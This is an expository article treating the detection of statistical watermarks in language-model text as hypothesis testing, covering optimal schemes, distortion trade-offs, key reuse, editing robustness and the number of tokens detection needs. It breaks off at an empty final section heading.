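# Optimal Statistical Watermarking of Language Models as Hypothesis Testing

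## How is detecting a watermark a hypothesis test?

A statistical watermark is a pattern that a language model's provider hides in the model's word choices so that someone who holds a secret can later recognise the text. Generating text already involves random choices, and the provider puts the pattern in those instead of adding hidden characters or a visible label. Detecting the watermark means testing statistically whether the words agree with the secret more closely than chance would explain.

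A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) illustrates this with a sentence about the weather that stops after "cold and". The model would rarely continue with "sugary", but "overcast" and "grey" both fit, and a random number determines which appears. A watermark replaces that random number with one computed from a secret key and the preceding few words. Readers who don't have the key notice nothing, but a detector can use it to recompute the numbers and compare them with the words.

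Since 2 August 2026, the European Union has required AI providers that serve its market to mark AI-generated content. Anthropic complies by using a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. Detection is available only in private preview to regulators, media, researchers and some other organisations, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

A watermark can only work where the model has a choice. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", there is only one right continuation, so a watermark can't put a pattern in the choice of words. The usual measure of choice is entropy, the average unpredictability of a random draw. For tokens with probabilities p₁, p₂, and so on, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, measured in nats. Two equally likely words give 0.69 nats, while two words with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.06.

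A second quantity, the total variation distance, measures how much a watermark changes the model's output. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no outcome in common. If a model would write "grey" and "overcast" half the time each, and a watermark shifts this to 70% and 30%, the distance is 0.2.

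A hypothesis test starts with a default assumption, called the null hypothesis, and a rejection region, which is the set of observations that will count as sufficient evidence against it. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a Type I error, and keeping a false one is a Type II error. In watermark detection, the null hypothesis is that the text is independent of the key. A Type I error is then a false alarm, such as accusing a student of using a language model to write an essay they wrote themselves, and a Type II error is a failure to detect watermarked text.

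### Drawing the text and the region together

Huang and colleagues gave this test a general form in *Towards Optimal Statistical Watermarking* (2023). The paper is by Baihe Huang, Hanlin Zhu, Banghua Zhu, Kannan Ramchandran, Michael I. Jordan, Jason D. Lee and Jiantao Jiao, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley. An early version, presented at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2023, does not list Ramchandran. The preprint followed that December and reached its third version in February 2024, and Huang and colleagues presented the work at another NeurIPS workshop later that year. They described their upper and lower bounds on the number of tokens a detector needs as "matching" in the 2023 abstract and "nearly matching" in the 2024 abstract.

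The paper's Problem 2.1 sets out the task in four steps.

1. The model and the prompt determine a probability distribution over whole texts. Call it ρ.
2. The provider designs a joint distribution of two random objects: a text X and a rejection region R, which is a set of texts. The distribution of X taken alone must lie within total variation distance ε of ρ. This ε is the distortion, and a scheme with ε = 0 is distortion-free.
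3. The provider draws X and R together, gives X to the user and passes R to the detector.
4. The detector later receives some text and checks whether it lies in R. If it does, the detector calls the text watermarked.

A coupling is a joint distribution with prescribed separate distributions, and the coupling in step 3 is what makes detection possible. R can be so small a set of texts that an unrelated text almost never falls into it, yet X can still fall inside nearly every time because the provider draws X and R jointly. The miss rate β is the probability that X falls outside R.

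The null hypothesis is that the text is independent of R. The false-alarm rate α, as Huang and colleagues define it, is the highest probability of a false alarm over all possible ways of producing a text without reference to R, whether the source is a novelist, a legal template or another company's model. The worst case is a source that always produces the same text, because a source's false-alarm probability is an average over its texts and cannot exceed the highest probability for any single text. The condition is therefore that no text may lie in R with probability above α, which a provider can guarantee without knowing anything about how people write.

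Independence from the key is not the same as human authorship. If someone writes an essay and then has Claude translate it, the translation depends on the key, so a detector that flags it has made no error in the sense of the test. Anthropic accordingly describes a detected mark as a signal that Claude processed the content, which may have originated elsewhere. A negative result does not establish that a person wrote the text either, because a text outside R may be too short or too heavily edited to show the pattern.

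The provider cannot literally hand over a set of texts, as step 3 describes, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 200 tokens. A pseudorandom function solves this problem. It is a deterministic function that takes a secret key and some input, here the preceding few tokens, and returns numbers that nobody without the key can feasibly tell from random ones. The generator uses these numbers to choose tokens. The detector, given the same key and a text, recomputes the numbers, scores how well the tokens agree with them, and compares the score with a threshold. R is the set of all texts that would pass the threshold under that key, but the detector only has to check whether the text it is given is in R.

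Known schemes fit this description. In the Kirchenbauer scheme, R contains the texts with unusually many tokens from a keyed "green" list, and in the Aaronson scheme it contains the texts whose tokens match keyed random numbers unusually well. Both detectors are model-agnostic, meaning they need only the text and the key. Problem 2.1 also allows regions that depend on ρ, but a detector would need the model and the prompt to check them.

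### Why the region has to be random

Suppose a provider skipped the key and settled on one region S for good. Under the worst-case definition of α this fails at once, because somebody could happen to write a text in S, and the false-alarm rate for that text is 1. Weaken the definition, then, and count false alarms only on the model's own unwatermarked output. He, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Watermark Generation under Type I and Type II Errors*, analysed this version in a paper that He and colleagues later published in the statistics journal *Biometrika*. They bound the damage for a whole family of distance measures. For total variation distance the argument takes two lines. The original model puts probability at most α on S, and the watermarked model must put at least 1 − β there. The two distributions therefore differ by at least 1 − α − β on that one set, so

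distortion ≥ 1 − α − β.

A false-alarm rate of 0.01 and a miss rate of 0.05 require a distortion of at least 0.94, close to the maximum of 1. He and colleagues show that a provider can attain this bound by drawing a text from the model and releasing it if it lies in S. If it does not, the provider releases it with a probability of about 1 in 1,900 and otherwise draws again. This takes 95 drafts, on average, for every text released.

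A random region can give the same error rates with zero distortion. For example, a model might produce one of 100 texts, all equally likely. The key is a random number k from 1 to 100, and R contains only text k. The generator outputs text k with probability 0.95 and otherwise picks one of the other 99 at random. Each text lies in R for one key in 100, so α = 0.01 even in the worst case, and β = 0.05 by construction. Averaged over the keys, text 7 appears with probability 0.0095 from its own key and 0.0005 from the others, for a total of 0.01, its original probability. The same holds for every other text, so ε = 0.

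This does not contradict the bound for fixed regions, which still applies to each key separately. Write P_k for the distribution of the output under key k, and R_k for the region that goes with it. As before, the distance between P_k and ρ is at least P_k(R_k) − ρ(R_k). Averaged over keys, the first term is 1 − β, and the second is the probability that an unwatermarked text from the model falls into the region, which is at most α. Hence

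average over k of TV(P_k, ρ) ≥ 1 − α − β, while ε = TV(average over k of P_k, ρ).

The two lines average over keys at different stages. The fixed-region bound is an average of the distances between each key's output and the original. The distortion in Problem 2.1 is the distance between the average output and the original, so an excess of some text under one key can cancel its shortage under others. In the toy model, the distance is 0.94 for every key. In general, some keys may distort less, but if the average distance is 0.94, fewer than 12% of keys can have a distance below one half.

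He and colleagues object to theories that rely on shared randomness. They argue that a deployed system generates the shared sequence with a keyed pseudorandom function, so the sequence is deterministic and the system loses fidelity in a way these theories leave out. The derivation shows that they are right for someone who sees many outputs under the same key, because those outputs come from P_k. For someone who sees a single output and does not know the key, the output comes from the average over keys, which the watermark leaves unchanged. Even with many outputs under one key, the texts need not be any worse to read, since text 7 in the toy model is as good as text 8, but they are less varied.

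### When the same key serves many texts

Using a fresh key for every text would avoid this problem, but the detector would not know which key to try. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* that trying M keys raises a false-alarm rate of α per key to 1 − (1 − α)^M. At α = 0.01, a detector that tries 100 keys would flag 63% of unwatermarked texts. Providers therefore tend to keep one secret key and vary the pseudorandom function's output with the preceding tokens. This works like a fresh key as long as the preceding tokens are new, but when they recur, the function returns the same numbers.

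The clearest case is one prompt submitted repeatedly with a fixed key. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark*, proved that no detectable watermark preserves the model's distribution in this case. The inequality above leads to the same conclusion. If P_k equalled ρ for every key, then 1 − α − β could not exceed zero, so the detection rate for watermarked text could not exceed the allowed false-alarm rate.

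How much this matters depends on the use. *SOLO* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested the default watermark of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, which applies the Aaronson scheme with the last four tokens of the response as context. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave ten short answers to each of 600 trivia questions. All ten answers were identical for 36% of the questions without the watermark and for 99.9% with it. Applications often treat agreement among answers as a sign of confidence, but with the watermark, the share of answers that agreed no longer predicted correctness better than chance. On school mathematics problems, where the answers are longer and can diverge, only 8% of requests produced ten identical responses.

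Guo and colleagues propose a stricter standard, K-sample distortion-freeness, which requires K responses to one prompt to be jointly distributed like K independent draws from the unwatermarked model. The existing ways to meet it reduce detection power. On mathematics answers in a structured format, at a 1% false-alarm rate, a single fixed key detected 51.6% of watermarked responses. Using ten separate keys, with a threshold raised to compensate for ten tests, detected 33.1%. Keeping a list of the contexts already used within a request, and falling back on true randomness whenever one recurred, detected 28.6%, because only 53% of the scored tokens still carried the watermark.

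*TextSeal* (2026) uses fewer resources by switching at random between two keys, but Guo and colleagues calculate that this leaves 82% of the unwanted agreement in place at vLLM's default setting. Their own method keeps the list of used contexts and adds tokens from further back to each context, so that parallel responses collide less often. This raises the watermarked share from 53% to 68% on the same task. The guarantee covers one request at a time, because a second request with the same prompt starts with an empty list and reuses the same keyed numbers.

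## What is the best possible watermark, and what does distortion buy?

Problem 2.1 lets the provider choose any joint distribution of text and region that respects the limits on false alarms and distortion. Theorem 3.2 of Huang and colleagues identifies the choice with the lowest miss rate, which they call the uniformly most powerful watermark. Without distortion, it works like this:

1. Draw a text x from the model's distribution ρ.
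2. With probability min(1, α/ρ(x)), let R contain x and nothing else.
3. Otherwise, leave R empty.

The third step gives up some detections to limit false accusations. Suppose a model gives one particular answer half the time. If R always contained the answer drawn, it would contain this one for half of all keys, and a person who happened to write the same thing would be falsely accused with probability 1/2, which step 2 reduces to α.

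*Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs* (Haiyun He, Yepeng Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to follow by hand. (This is a different group from the He and colleagues of the fixed-region bound.) A model can write only three texts, a, b and c, with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the permitted false-alarm rate is α = 1/4. The generator and the detector share one random number u between 0 and 1, which determines the region and most of the text.

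| Value of u | Text | Region R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | a | {a} |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | b | {b} |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | c | {c} |
| 2/3 to 1 | a with probability 3/4, otherwise b | empty |

Text a appears with probability 1/4 from the first row and 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4 from the last, for a total of 1/2, as in the original model. The other two texts also keep their probabilities, so ε = 0. An unrelated writer who produces a or b triggers a false alarm with probability 1/4, and one who produces c with probability 1/6. The detector misses a watermarked text only when u falls in the last row, so β = 1/3.

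### Why no scheme can do better

The proof takes a few lines. For any scheme without distortion, let D(x) be the probability that the provider outputs x and R contains x. D(x) cannot exceed ρ(x), because the provider outputs x no more often than that. Nor can it exceed α, because R contains x with probability at most α. Adding up over all texts, the detection probability is at most Σ min(ρ(x), α). Since the probabilities ρ(x) sum to 1, this means

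β ≥ Σ max(ρ(x) − α, 0).

The construction above reaches min(ρ(x), α) for every text, so it attains the bound. In the example, the three texts contribute 1/4, 1/4 and 1/6 to detection, for a total of 2/3.

Only texts with a probability above α add to the miss rate. If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.9 and α is 0.01, at least 89% of its outputs go undetected, however the provider uses the key. A 200-token answer at 0.5 nats per token typically has a probability of around e⁻¹⁰⁰, far below α, so the optimal scheme detects it almost every time without changing the model's distribution.

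### Detection by regenerating the text

In practice, the detector runs the same model on the same prompt with the same random seed and checks whether the output is identical to the text it received. If the text's probability is above α, the detector must also apply the clipping, which requires knowing that probability. The detector therefore needs the model and the prompt, but people who copy an answer into an essay rarely include the prompt. Huang and colleagues propose checking instruction datasets, which contain both prompts and answers for training language models. A provider could test whether someone had built such a dataset from its model's outputs.

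Getting exactly the same text twice is hard. *EigenAI* (2026) reports a test of a system for reproducible model outputs on two separate machines with Nvidia H100 chips, using summarisation, reasoning and code prompts. With the seed and the software fixed, all 10,000 runs matched exactly, down to the numerical scores from which the model computes its probabilities. The scores differed by about one part in ten million between an H100 and an older A100. A difference that small will rarely change a token, but one changed token breaks the match and changes the context for every token after it.

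Few deployed systems are so tightly controlled, and repeated runs often diverge through harmless numerical noise. *DiFR* (2025) therefore compares the tokens with a trusted reference run that uses the same seed, and tolerates small discrepancies. It is designed to check that a provider ran the model it promised, and it reliably detected a model with coarsely rounded weights within 300 tokens. A watermark detector could also accept near matches, but it would then flag more texts, so its false-alarm rate would have to be recalculated.

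Choosing the seed raises the problem of key reuse again. If the seed is computed from the key and the prompt, everyone who submits that prompt gets the same answer. Fresh seeds avoid this but cause false alarms to accumulate, as Wu and colleagues calculated.

### The price of a lower miss rate

A provider that accepts some distortion can replace ρ with another distribution within total variation distance ε and apply the same construction to it. Moving probability from texts with probability above α to texts with probability below α lowers the miss rate β. In the example, moving 1/12 from a to c gives the probabilities 5/12, 1/3 and 1/4. The miss rate falls to (5/12 − 1/4) + (1/3 − 1/4) = 1/4, so a distortion of 1/12 lowers β by 1/12. One output in twelve is now c instead of a, and the detector catches all of these.

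Each text can contribute at most 1/4 to detection, so three texts can contribute at most 3/4. Text c has now reached its limit, so more distortion does not improve detection any further.

This is why the closed formula in Theorem 3.2 has a condition. Write Ω for the set of possible texts and |Ω| for their number. Let E be the total excess of probabilities above α, and S the total room below it:

E = Σ max(ρ(x) − α, 0) and S = Σ max(α − ρ(x), 0).

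The difference S − E is the sum of α − ρ(x) over all texts, which is α|Ω| − 1. The room is therefore large enough for the whole excess exactly when |Ω| ≥ 1/α. Huang and colleagues assume this, and their miss rate is E − ε, or zero if ε is larger than E. He, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretically Grounded Framework for LLM Watermarking*, gave the same formula under the condition that ε is at most S. The 2026 paper by Haiyun He and colleagues covers every case:

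β = max(E − min(ε, S), 0).

In the example, E = 1/3 and S = 1/12. Adding a fourth text that the original model never generates raises S to 1/3, and distortion can then eliminate all misses.

| Distortion ε | Lowest β with three texts | Lowest β with the fourth text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| 1/3 | 1/4 | 0 |

Language models nearly always meet the condition. Two tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 allow ten billion texts, enough for any α down to 10⁻¹⁰. The condition fails when the format allows too few answers. If a model may answer only "yes" or "no", a detector at α = 0.01 misses at least 98% of the model's answers, no matter how much distortion the provider accepts.

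The fourth text also shows a weakness of total variation distance as a measure of quality. The distance depends on how often the output changes, but not on whether the replacement is a good paraphrase or gibberish. A distortion of 1/3 might be harmless or ruinous, depending on the fourth text.

The trade is worst for a deterministic model, which gives a single answer with probability 1. Here E = 1 − α, so, given enough possible texts, β = 1 − α − ε as long as this is not negative. With no distortion, the detector flags watermarked text at rate α, the same rate at which it raises a false alarm on that answer. This is the same trade as for a fixed region. A random region helps only if the text is also random, so that the two can be coupled.

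### Does the limit hold for every detector?

Haiyun He and colleagues observe that their limit matches the one from 2023. They describe their own result as the minimum over all detectors and watermarking schemes, but they understate the 2023 theorem by describing it as optimal "for their specific detector".

For each key, any deterministic keyed detector, including the Kirchenbauer and Aaronson detectors, accepts a fixed set of texts, the region R. Because the key is random, the scheme is a joint distribution of X and R, and Theorem 3.2 already takes the minimum over all such distributions. This includes detectors that toss a coin in doubtful cases, if the coin counts as part of the randomness that determines R. The 2026 proof of the lower bound uses the same two inequalities, D(x) ≤ ρ(x) and D(x) ≤ α.

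The later paper adds the formula for small Ω, a version for other measures of distortion, and an answer for providers who cannot choose how the key is distributed. If the key is a continuous random number such as u, some scheme always reaches the limit. A discrete key may be too coarse to reach it. Suppose the key in the three-text example is a single fair coin toss. To reach the limit, the key values reserved for text b must have a total probability between 1/4 and 1/3, but each side of the coin has probability 1/2. No scheme with this key can bring β down to 1/3, even if the detector can also toss coins of its own. A key with twelve equally likely values is enough, with three for a, three for b, two for c and four for the empty region.

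### When someone edits the text

The optimal region contains at most one text, so changing a single word prevents detection. Huang and colleagues therefore extend the problem with a perturbation graph, which has an arrow from each text to itself and to every text an editor could turn it into. A watermarked text counts as detected only if the region R contains every text its arrows lead to, because the editor may pick any of them.

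The optimal scheme in Theorem 4.4 enlarges the region accordingly. After drawing a text y, the provider marks it with some probability q(y), which means setting R to the full set of texts that y's arrows lead to. Otherwise R stays empty. An unrelated text z now lies in R whenever the provider has drawn and marked any text that leads to z. The best marking probabilities solve a linear program, an optimisation in which the objective and the constraints are all linear:

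maximise Σ ρ(y) q(y), subject to

- for every z, the sum of ρ(y) q(y) over all y that lead to z is at most α;
- for every y, q(y) lies between 0 and 1.

The miss rate is 1 minus the maximum. In the example, suppose an editor can turn a into b, perhaps by deleting a word, but can make no other change. Marking a now also puts b into the region, so a and b have to share b's allowance of 1/4. Together they contribute 1/4 to detection instead of 1/2. Text c still contributes 1/6, so detection drops from 2/3 to 5/12, and β rises from 1/3 to 7/12.

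The theorem as printed also requires all the marking probabilities to sum to at most 1, which appears to be an error. Without editing, the optimal scheme marks a, b and c with probabilities 1/2, 3/4 and 1, which sum to 9/4. The extra constraint forbids this scheme and raises β from 1/3, the value given by Theorem 3.2, to 7/12. With the edit from a to b, the constraint gives β = 2/3. The constraint also seems to contradict the paper's Remark 4.5.

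The proof does not need the constraint either. Each q(y) is a probability conditional on the text being y, and probabilities conditional on different events can sum to any amount. A direct argument confirms this. For any scheme without distortion, let D(y) be the probability that the provider outputs y and R contains every edit of y. Then D(y) is at most ρ(y). For a given z, consider the texts y that can be edited into z. Their events are mutually exclusive and each puts z into R, so the sum of D(y) over these texts is at most α. Substituting D(y) = ρ(y) q(y) into these two bounds gives the constraints listed above, and no others are necessary.

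Under the corrected program, the provider can detect every marked text despite editing exactly when no text z is reachable from more than a fraction α of the model's output. Suppose a model chooses between two equally likely tokens at each of 200 positions, and an editor can swap up to 80 of them for the alternative. The chance that a random output lies within 80 swaps of any given text is about 0.3%. This is below α = 0.01, so the optimal detector still catches every marked text, by regenerating the original and accepting up to 80 disagreements. With 100 swaps, the chance is about 53%, and the best possible detection rate falls to 0.01/0.53, or about 2%.

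A paraphraser may change every word as long as the meaning survives. The 2024 paper by Haiyun He and colleagues models this by sorting texts into classes, such as all the texts with one meaning, and assuming that the editor cannot move a text out of its class. The lowest miss rate then has the same form as before, but with the probabilities of classes instead of single texts. Putting a and b into one class gives 5/6 − 1/4 = 7/12, which agrees with the linear program only without the extra constraint. Against such an editor, variety of wording no longer helps the provider. If 90% of a model's answers to a question mean the same thing, then at α = 0.01 and without distortion, at least 89% of its answers escape detection.

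## What is lost when the detector does not know the model, and how much text is needed?

The optimal watermark's detector needs the model and the prompt, but a teacher checking an essay has neither. Huang and colleagues therefore define model-agnostic watermarking in Problem 2.4. The provider first chooses one probability distribution for the region R. Then, for every model, it chooses a distortion-free coupling of the text with a region drawn from that distribution. The generator still uses the model's probabilities to choose the text, but the detector needs only the key, because the procedure for turning the key into R is the same for every model.

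The loss is the scheme's miss rate minus that of the optimal watermark for the same model and α. It varies from model to model, and the provider has to choose the distribution of R without knowing which model will use it. Huang and colleagues therefore look for the distribution whose largest loss over all models is as small as possible.

### A random share of all texts

According to Theorem 3.10, the best region R is a random subset containing a fraction α of all possible texts, with every subset of that size equally likely. Each text then lies in R with probability α, which respects the limit on false alarms. A detector can easily imitate such a region with a pseudorandom function that maps the key and the whole text to a number between 0 and 1. The text counts as part of R if the number is below α.

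The worst case is a model that chooses uniformly among 1/α texts. Take α = 0.01 and the earlier toy model with 100 equally likely texts, now scattered among a million possible ones. R holds 10,000 of the million, and so on average one of the model's 100. A provider that can fit R to the model makes sure that R always contains exactly one of them, outputs that one, and never misses. The model-agnostic region contains exactly one of them for 37% of keys, two or more for 26%, and none for the remaining 37%. If there are several, the generator can output only one, so the others are wasted. If there are none, the detector misses the text whatever the generator does. The miss rate is therefore about

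(1 − α)^(1/α) = 0.99^100 = 0.366,

and it tends to 1/e, or 0.368, as α approaches zero.

No other distribution of R has a smaller worst-case miss rate. Each text may lie in R with probability at most α, so R contains on average at most a share α of all texts. If R contains a share s of all texts, it misses 100 randomly chosen texts with probability of about (1 − s)^100. This function is convex, so varying s around its average can only raise the average miss rate. A constant share of α is therefore best, and even then the miss rate averages 0.366 over all choices of 100 texts, so it must be at least that high for some choice.

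The loss is smaller when there are few possible texts. It is exactly C(|Ω| − 1/α, α|Ω|) / C(|Ω|, α|Ω|). At α = 1/4, this is 0 for four texts, 0.21 for eight and 0.25 for twelve, and it approaches 0.32 as the number of texts grows. With four texts, R is a single text picked at random. The earlier example with a, b, c and a fourth text that the model never writes therefore has a miss rate of 1/3 whether or not the detector knows the model.

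### A coupling that exists but has no recipe

For equally likely texts, the generator's rule is simple: pick at random among the model's texts that lie in R, or among all of them if none does. Uneven probabilities make this harder, because the generator has to favour different texts under different keys and still reproduce the model's distribution on average. Huang and colleagues prove that it can do so with a 1965 theorem by Volker Strassen. A coupling with a miss rate of at most β exists exactly when every set U of texts satisfies

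ρ(U) ≤ P(R contains at least one text from U) + β.

The condition is necessary because the detector can catch a text from U only if R contains one. Strassen showed that these conditions together are also sufficient.

Let U contain k texts, and let E again be the total excess of probabilities above α. Then ρ(U) is at most E + αk, and R misses all k texts with probability of about (1 − α)^k. The condition therefore holds for U if β is at least E + αk − 1 + (1 − α)^k. For k ≤ 1/α, this bound is largest at k = 1/α, where it equals E + (1 − α)^(1/α). Larger sets do not require a larger β, because ρ(U) cannot exceed 1. Since E is the miss rate of the optimal watermark, the loss is at most (1 − α)^(1/α) for every model.

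The proof does not include a practical method for choosing which text to output. A computer could find the coupling by linear programming if there were only a few possible texts, but not if there were 10¹⁰⁰⁰. If every text is very improbable, a provider could approximate the coupling by generating drafts until one is in R. At α = 0.01, that takes about 100 drafts for each text released.

### Why longer texts reduce the loss

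A model with only 100 possible answers is an extreme case. If a model gives no single text a probability above κ, Theorem 3.13 bounds the loss by about (1 − α)^(1/κ). For κ = 0.001 and α = 0.01, the loss is at most about 0.99^1000, or 0.00004.

The formula also shows how much is lost when the detector does not know the model. The optimal watermark misses nothing once κ, the probability of the most likely text, is at most α. For a model-agnostic detector, κ ≤ α/ln(1/β) is enough to keep the miss rate below β. At β = 0.01, this threshold is 4.6 times lower than the optimal watermark's. If each further token multiplies the probability of the most likely text by 0.6, three more tokens are enough to make up the difference.

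### Counting tokens

To turn this into a number of tokens, Huang and colleagues assume that the model draws every token independently from the same distribution, with entropy h. Real text is not like this, since each word depends on those before it, but the assumption makes exact counts possible. Theorem 3.14 bounds the number of tokens that the optimal watermark needs, and Corollary 3.16 gives the number for model-agnostic detectors as of order

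(ln(1/h)/h) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/β)),

leaving out factors that depend on the size of the vocabulary. Earlier analyses of practical schemes had arrived at 1/h².

A source with two tokens shows where ln(1/h)/h comes from. Suppose each token is "a" with probability 0.99 and "b" with probability 0.01, which gives h ≈ 0.056, and let α = β = 0.01. The most likely text of n tokens is all a's and has probability 0.99^n. Any text with a "b" has probability below α, so only the all-a text adds to the optimal watermark's miss rate, which is 0.99^n − 0.01. The miss rate falls to β = 0.01 when 0.99^n reaches 0.02, at 390 tokens.

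With probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, h is about 0.0079, and the same calculation gives 3,911 tokens. The entropy has fallen by a factor of seven and the count has risen by a factor of ten, which is closer to the twelvefold rise in ln(1/h)/h than to the fiftyfold rise in 1/h². The count depends on how long it takes for a "b" to become likely, which is about 1/p tokens when "b" has a small probability p. The entropy is about p(1 + ln(1/p)), so 1/p grows roughly like ln(1/h)/h.

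The model-agnostic region needs no more text than the optimal one here. Strassen's condition is strictest when the set U contains only the all-a text, where it requires 0.99^n ≤ 0.01 + β. This is the same inequality as before, so the counts of 390 and 3,911 hold for both detectors.

A large vocabulary can considerably raise the number of tokens needed. Suppose one token is very common and 100,000 others share the remaining probability equally. Each rare token then carries more entropy, so rare tokens must appear less often for the same h. At h = 0.056, the common token has a probability of 0.9969, and the optimal watermark needs about 1,280 tokens instead of 390.

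### When the two error rates are far apart

Corollary 3.16 presents its formula as both an upper and a lower bound, up to constant factors. Huang and colleagues take the lower bound from Theorem 3.14, but the theorem's bound is weaker. It is the larger of two terms. The first is ln(1/h)/h times the smaller of ln(1/α) and ln(1/β), and the second is ln(1/α)/h. The smaller logarithm is of the same order as the sum of the two only if ln(1/α) and ln(1/β) are of the same order.

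The two-token source with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 shows the difference. Both detectors need the token counts in this table.

| α | β | Tokens needed | Increase over first row | Increase according to the corollary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 390 | – | – |
| 0.01 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 459 | 1.2 times | 3 times |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 654 | 1.7 times | 2 times |

At 459 tokens or more, even the all-a text has a probability below 0.01, and the detector misses no watermarked text. Lowering the target miss rate further therefore requires no more tokens, but the corollary's formula grows without limit as the target falls. For other sources, Theorem 3.13 shows that the number of tokens needed grows no faster than ln(1/α) + ln ln(1/β), so the corollary's lower bound fails when β is far below α.

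The opposite case matters more in practice, because a provider would usually rather miss a text than make a false accusation. In the example, the provider can cut the false-alarm rate from one in a hundred to one in a million with 264 extra tokens. Here the corollary multiplies ln(1/α) by ln(1/h)/h, but Theorem 3.14 shows that for a two-token vocabulary the optimal watermark needs only ln(1/α)/h once this is the larger term.

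A small change to the proof shows that model-agnostic detectors share this advantage. The changed proof sets aside all texts with a probability above α/ln(2/β). If the model writes one of these with probability at most β/2, Strassen's condition guarantees a total miss rate of at most β. The upper bound of Theorem 3.14 therefore also applies to model-agnostic detectors, with α/ln(2/β) in place of α and β/2 in place of β. The corollary's formula is sound when ln(1/α) and ln(1/β) are of similar size, but otherwise it can overstate how much text is needed.

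### Fitting the key to the model

None of this gives the generator a usable rule. In *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs*, Haiyun He and colleagues construct one by letting the distribution of the key depend on the model. Their key is a random symbol, and a fixed function maps each symbol to either a text or a blank. The detector flags a text if the symbol maps to it. The detector uses the same function for every model, and only the probabilities of the symbols change. The symbols for a text x have a total probability of min(ρ(x), α), and the remaining probability goes to the blank, which takes the place of the empty region in the three-text example. The detector misses a text only when the symbol maps to the blank, so the scheme reaches the lowest possible miss rate.

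He et al. call this detector model-agnostic because the model does not appear in its rule. Under the 2023 definition, the scheme is not model-agnostic, because the distribution of R depends on ρ. The scheme's rejection region is the same as in Theorem 3.2. A detector with a secret key can compute uniform random numbers, but it needs the model's probabilities to turn them into symbols with the right frequencies. The provider could instead send the detector the symbol for each text, but the symbol determines the text, so this amounts to keeping a copy of every watermarked output.

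The paper also analyzes the case where the symbol is uniform over all possible texts and the detector again looks for an exact match. The toy model with 100 texts among a million would then escape detection 99.99% of the time. He and colleagues attribute the gap to fixing both the key's distribution and the detector in advance. Most of the gap comes from this particular detector, which accepts one text in a million although α would allow one in a hundred. The random subset of Theorem 3.10 is also independent of the model, but it misses only 36.6% of the time.

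### A token-by-token algorithm

An earlier paper by Haiyun He and colleagues, presented at NeurIPS 2025, makes the idea practical by applying it to one token at a time. Its algorithm, DAWA (Distribution-Adaptive Watermarking Algorithm), generates each token in three steps.

1. Take the model's probabilities for the next token, cap each at 0.2, and give the excess to a blank.
2. Draw a token or the blank from these capped probabilities, using random numbers computed from the key and the preceding tokens.
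3. Output the token, if there is one. If the draw is blank, pick a token at random in proportion to its excess over the cap.

The capped part and the excess add up to the original probability, so each token keeps its distribution. For detection, a smaller surrogate model estimates the token probabilities from the text without the prompt. The surrogate must tokenize text the same way as the original model. The detector repeats the first two steps with these estimates and flags the text if the share of draws that match the actual tokens exceeds a threshold.

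The cap protects human writers from accidental matches on predictable words, as clipping at α does for whole texts in the optimal scheme. Because the detector applies the cap to the surrogate's own estimates, a poor estimate can cause missed detections but cannot raise the chance of an accidental match above 0.2 per token, as long as the keyed numbers are fresh. He and colleagues used this to derive a limit on false alarms for a whole text, and checked it on 100,000 unwatermarked texts with a cap of 0.1. At a threshold where the theoretical limit was 0.9%, the detector flagged 0.01% of the texts.

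The main experiments used 200-token texts generated from the openings of news articles and from questions that ask for a long explanation. Llama2-7B served as the surrogate for Llama2-13B, and Mistral-7B for Mistral-8×7B. The thresholds came from the test data, so the 1% false-alarm rate in the results below is an average over unwatermarked texts, not the worst case that α describes.

| Watermarked texts detected | DAWA | Aaronson scheme | Kirchenbauer scheme |
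|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B, news | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99.1% |
| Llama2-13B, questions | 99.7% | 99.1% | 97.4% |
| Mistral-8×7B, news | 99.8% | 98.9% | 99.5% |
| Mistral-8×7B, questions | 99.9% | 97.0% | 98.3% |

All three schemes are close to the maximum, so DAWA has little room to show an advantage. Replacing about 35% of the tokens made the differences clearer on the questions, where DAWA still detected 96.9% of the Llama texts and the Aaronson scheme detected 88.7%. On news, the two were almost level, at 86.0% and 85.8%.

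The surrogate can be much smaller than the original model and come from a different developer. With GPT-2 Large as the surrogate, the detector identified 99.0% of texts from GPT-J-6B, which has about eight times as many parameters. In a separate test with Llama2-13B, withholding the prompt lowered detection only slightly, from 98.9% to 98.3%.

A difference in perplexity casts doubt on the comparison. He and colleagues used GPT-3 to compute the texts' perplexity, which measures how unpredictable they are to a language model. It averaged 6.5 for DAWA and 11.7 for the Aaronson scheme. Two distortion-free watermarks on the same model, with the same settings, should produce equally predictable text on average. The difference may come from unequal sampling settings or repeated contexts, and either could also have affected the detection rates.

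Choosing the best scheme for each token does not give the best scheme for the whole text. Suppose DAWA watermarks the source with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, using a perfect surrogate and fresh random numbers for every token. The capped probabilities are 0.2 and 0.01, so a watermarked token matches the draw with probability 0.21. In an unrelated text consisting only of a's, each token matches with probability 0.20. Distinguishing these rates at α = β = 0.01 takes about 35,000 tokens, ninety times as many as the optimal watermark needs. Without the cap, every watermarked token would match, and a detector that required a match at every position would need only 459 tokens. A single wrong estimate by the surrogate could then make the detector miss the text.

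## How do the Kirchenbauer and Aaronson schemes compare with the optimum?

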